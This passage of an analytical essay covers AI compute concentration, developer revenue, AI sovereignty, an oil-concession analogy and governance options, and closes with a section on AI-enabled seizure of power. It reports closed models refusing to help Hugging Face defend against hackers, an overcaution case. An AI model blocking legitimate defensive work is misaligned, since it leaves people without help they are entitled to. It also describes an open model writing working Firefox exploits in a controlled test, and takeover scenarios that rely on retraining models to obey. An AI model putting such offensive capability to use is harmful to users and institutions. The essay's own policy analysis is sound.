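| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

The gap is widening in percentage points, but the ratio has hardly moved, so use is growing at nearly the same rate in both groups. AI use doesn't closely match where the chips are. Epoch AI estimates that 72% of the world's AI compute has gone to the United States since 2022, yet the country ranks 21st in use, according to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*. The United Arab Emirates leads with 73.3%, though its cloud regions had no GPUs in 2023. Microsoft's measure misses some new services, and a wider version is likely to raise China's figure.

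Income explains differences in AI use better than infrastructure does. India is the second-largest user of Anthropic's Claude in total but ranks 101st of 116 countries per working-age person, about where Anthropic would expect given its income (The Indian Express' *India is the No. 2 market for Claude* (2026)). On another Anthropic measure, a country's share of Claude use divided by its share of the world's working-age people, Australia scores 6.40, Uruguay 1.89 and Haiti 0.14, according to El Observador's *Uruguay lidera América Latina en uso per cápita de Claude*. Uruguay thus uses more than its share without being a computing power. But these figures count use, which may be as little as one question in three months, and a foreign government can still cut that use off, as the June order against Fable 5 did.

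Revenue is much more concentrated. OpenAI's sales were running at over $40 billion a year by August 2026, and Anthropic's at $65 billion by the end of July (You and Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*). Americans bought nearly two-thirds of what Anthropic, an American company, sold in 2025, so most of the rest of its income came from abroad.

Much of the developers' revenue then goes to the owners of infrastructure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute in the third quarter, almost 60% of its revenue. Nvidia sold $107.6 billion of data centre equipment in its latest quarter, more than the two developers together were earning in a year. The claim therefore holds up well on earnings for now, at least for the chip maker. The cloud companies have spent so much on building that their profits from AI will depend on the rent they collect over the next several years.

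It is less clear who will keep the profits from models. Morningstar's *Moats and Monetization in AI* favors the developers, because a large user base helps them improve their products and large orders get them cheaper chips. It also sets out the bearish case, in which open models catch up, prices collapse and customers can switch almost freely. Users gain from falling prices in the meantime. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices fell for any earlier transformative technology.

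### Is compute like oil?

Yew and colleagues compare today's sales of sovereign AI with the oil concessions of the twentieth century. Those concessions gave American and British companies exclusive rights over land in the Middle East, so a government could rule the land but have little say over the oil extracted from it. A country that hosts a foreign company's "sovereign" data centre may be in a similar position.

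Yew and colleagues also point out where the comparison fails. The oil companies came for a resource the host country had, whereas AI companies come to sell. Oil stays where it is, but a developer can build its next data centre in a neighbouring country if the host raises taxes, so the host has less leverage than an oil state had. The oil fields that governments nationalised in the 1970s kept producing for decades, but a seized data centre would be outdated within a few years and would still need foreign parts.

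Buyers of AI are better off than buyers of oil because oil is used up when burned, while a model can be copied for almost nothing and used for as long as the buyer has chips to run it on. After the oil embargo of 1973, importing countries built up emergency reserves. A government can do the same with AI by downloading the best open-weight models and keeping enough chips to run them for essential services, though this reserve won't include later improvements.

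### What governments should do about it

The most ambitious approach is national self-sufficiency. *Is AI Sovereignty Possible?* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) concludes that almost no country can achieve it, because AI depends on ten layers, including minerals, energy, chips, data and skilled people. The paper ranks China as a leader in all ten. But Stewart reports research showing that China is more exposed than the United States to disruption of the chip supply, so a country can lead in a layer and still depend on others for it.

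Tanner and colleagues, writing for the Brookings Institution and a Brussels think tank, propose "managed interdependence." A government would list what it depends on at each layer, decide which weaknesses it can afford to fix, spread its purchases over several suppliers and partners, and insist on standards that let it switch between them. Kenya, for example, might run an open-weight model for hospitals on its own machines and rent extra chips from companies in two jurisdictions.

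Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft fund Brookings, and the advice suits them because it lets countries keep buying from them. The advice is still realistic for a country with Kenya's budget, but its weak point is the choice of suppliers. Using two American suppliers gives no protection against an order from Washington, and the main alternatives are Chinese companies, which expose customers to demands from Beijing, or European companies, which have few chips.

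A third group wants to regulate the cloud providers or break them up. A regulator could forbid them to favour their own AI models, or make them sell their stakes in developers. Anthropic warns investors in its filing that the providers might favour their own models, which supports this group's concern. But Amazon has put about $18 billion into Anthropic and Google about $23 billion, and a ban on such investments might leave new developers short of money. Splitting Google's cloud from its AI laboratory would not increase the world's supply of chips. Fair access rules would probably help a start-up in Berlin or Ohio more than a break-up would, but neither would do much for a country without data centres.

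Others would accept concentration for the sake of security. A government can inspect a few large companies and order them to lock up a dangerous model, but it can't recall a model that people have already downloaded. Bogaart and colleagues describe a controlled test in which the open-weight GLM 5.3 used security fixes that had not yet reached users to write working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each. This is good evidence that open models carry risk, though concentrating AI in a few American companies would not have prevented it, because GLM is Chinese. Defenders use open models too. When hackers attacked Hugging Face, safeguards in closed models blocked its requests for help, so the company turned to GLM.

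### Power without consent

Accepting concentration also means trusting whoever ends up in charge. Rulers have always needed other people. A president who tried to stay in office illegally would fail if enough soldiers and officials refused to cooperate. If AI could do most of their work, a small group with enough chips might no longer need anyone's agreement. Stewart cites an upper-bound estimate that nearly 2 billion AI agents could soon exist if they run on cheap models. Whoever allocates the chips would decide what those agents do.

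Oil is a mild precedent. A government that can pay its army from oil revenue needs taxpayers less and has less reason to listen to them, though political scientists still argue about how strong this effect is.

Anyone trying to seize power with AI today would face rivals with nearly equal tools, because five companies have huge computing fleets and open-weight models are only months behind. This is a good objection, but it would be much weaker if two companies held 80% of the world's compute. A lead of a few months could also grow if AI began to speed up its own development, which Anthropic is counting on, according to thezvi's reading of its filing.

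Another objection is that data centres depend on electricity, engineers and a steady supply of new chips, and that an enemy can easily damage them, as drone attacks have already shown. Thousands of people could also stop the machines by refusing to work. This is the most convincing objection at present, but it will weaken if robots take over more of the maintenance.

Companies also find it hard to defy a state. Anthropic switched off its two best models within hours of receiving a letter from the Commerce Department. This difficulty makes a coup by a company's managers less likely but the government a more plausible danger, since the same few officials could demand the use of a model as well as its suspension. Courts, elections and a free press would still constrain them.

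Some safeguards would imitate people's ability to refuse orders. A company could require several people to approve any very large use of its chips, and developers could train models to refuse illegal orders. Neither is secure against the person in charge, because anyone with a model's parameters and enough chips can usually retrain it to obey.
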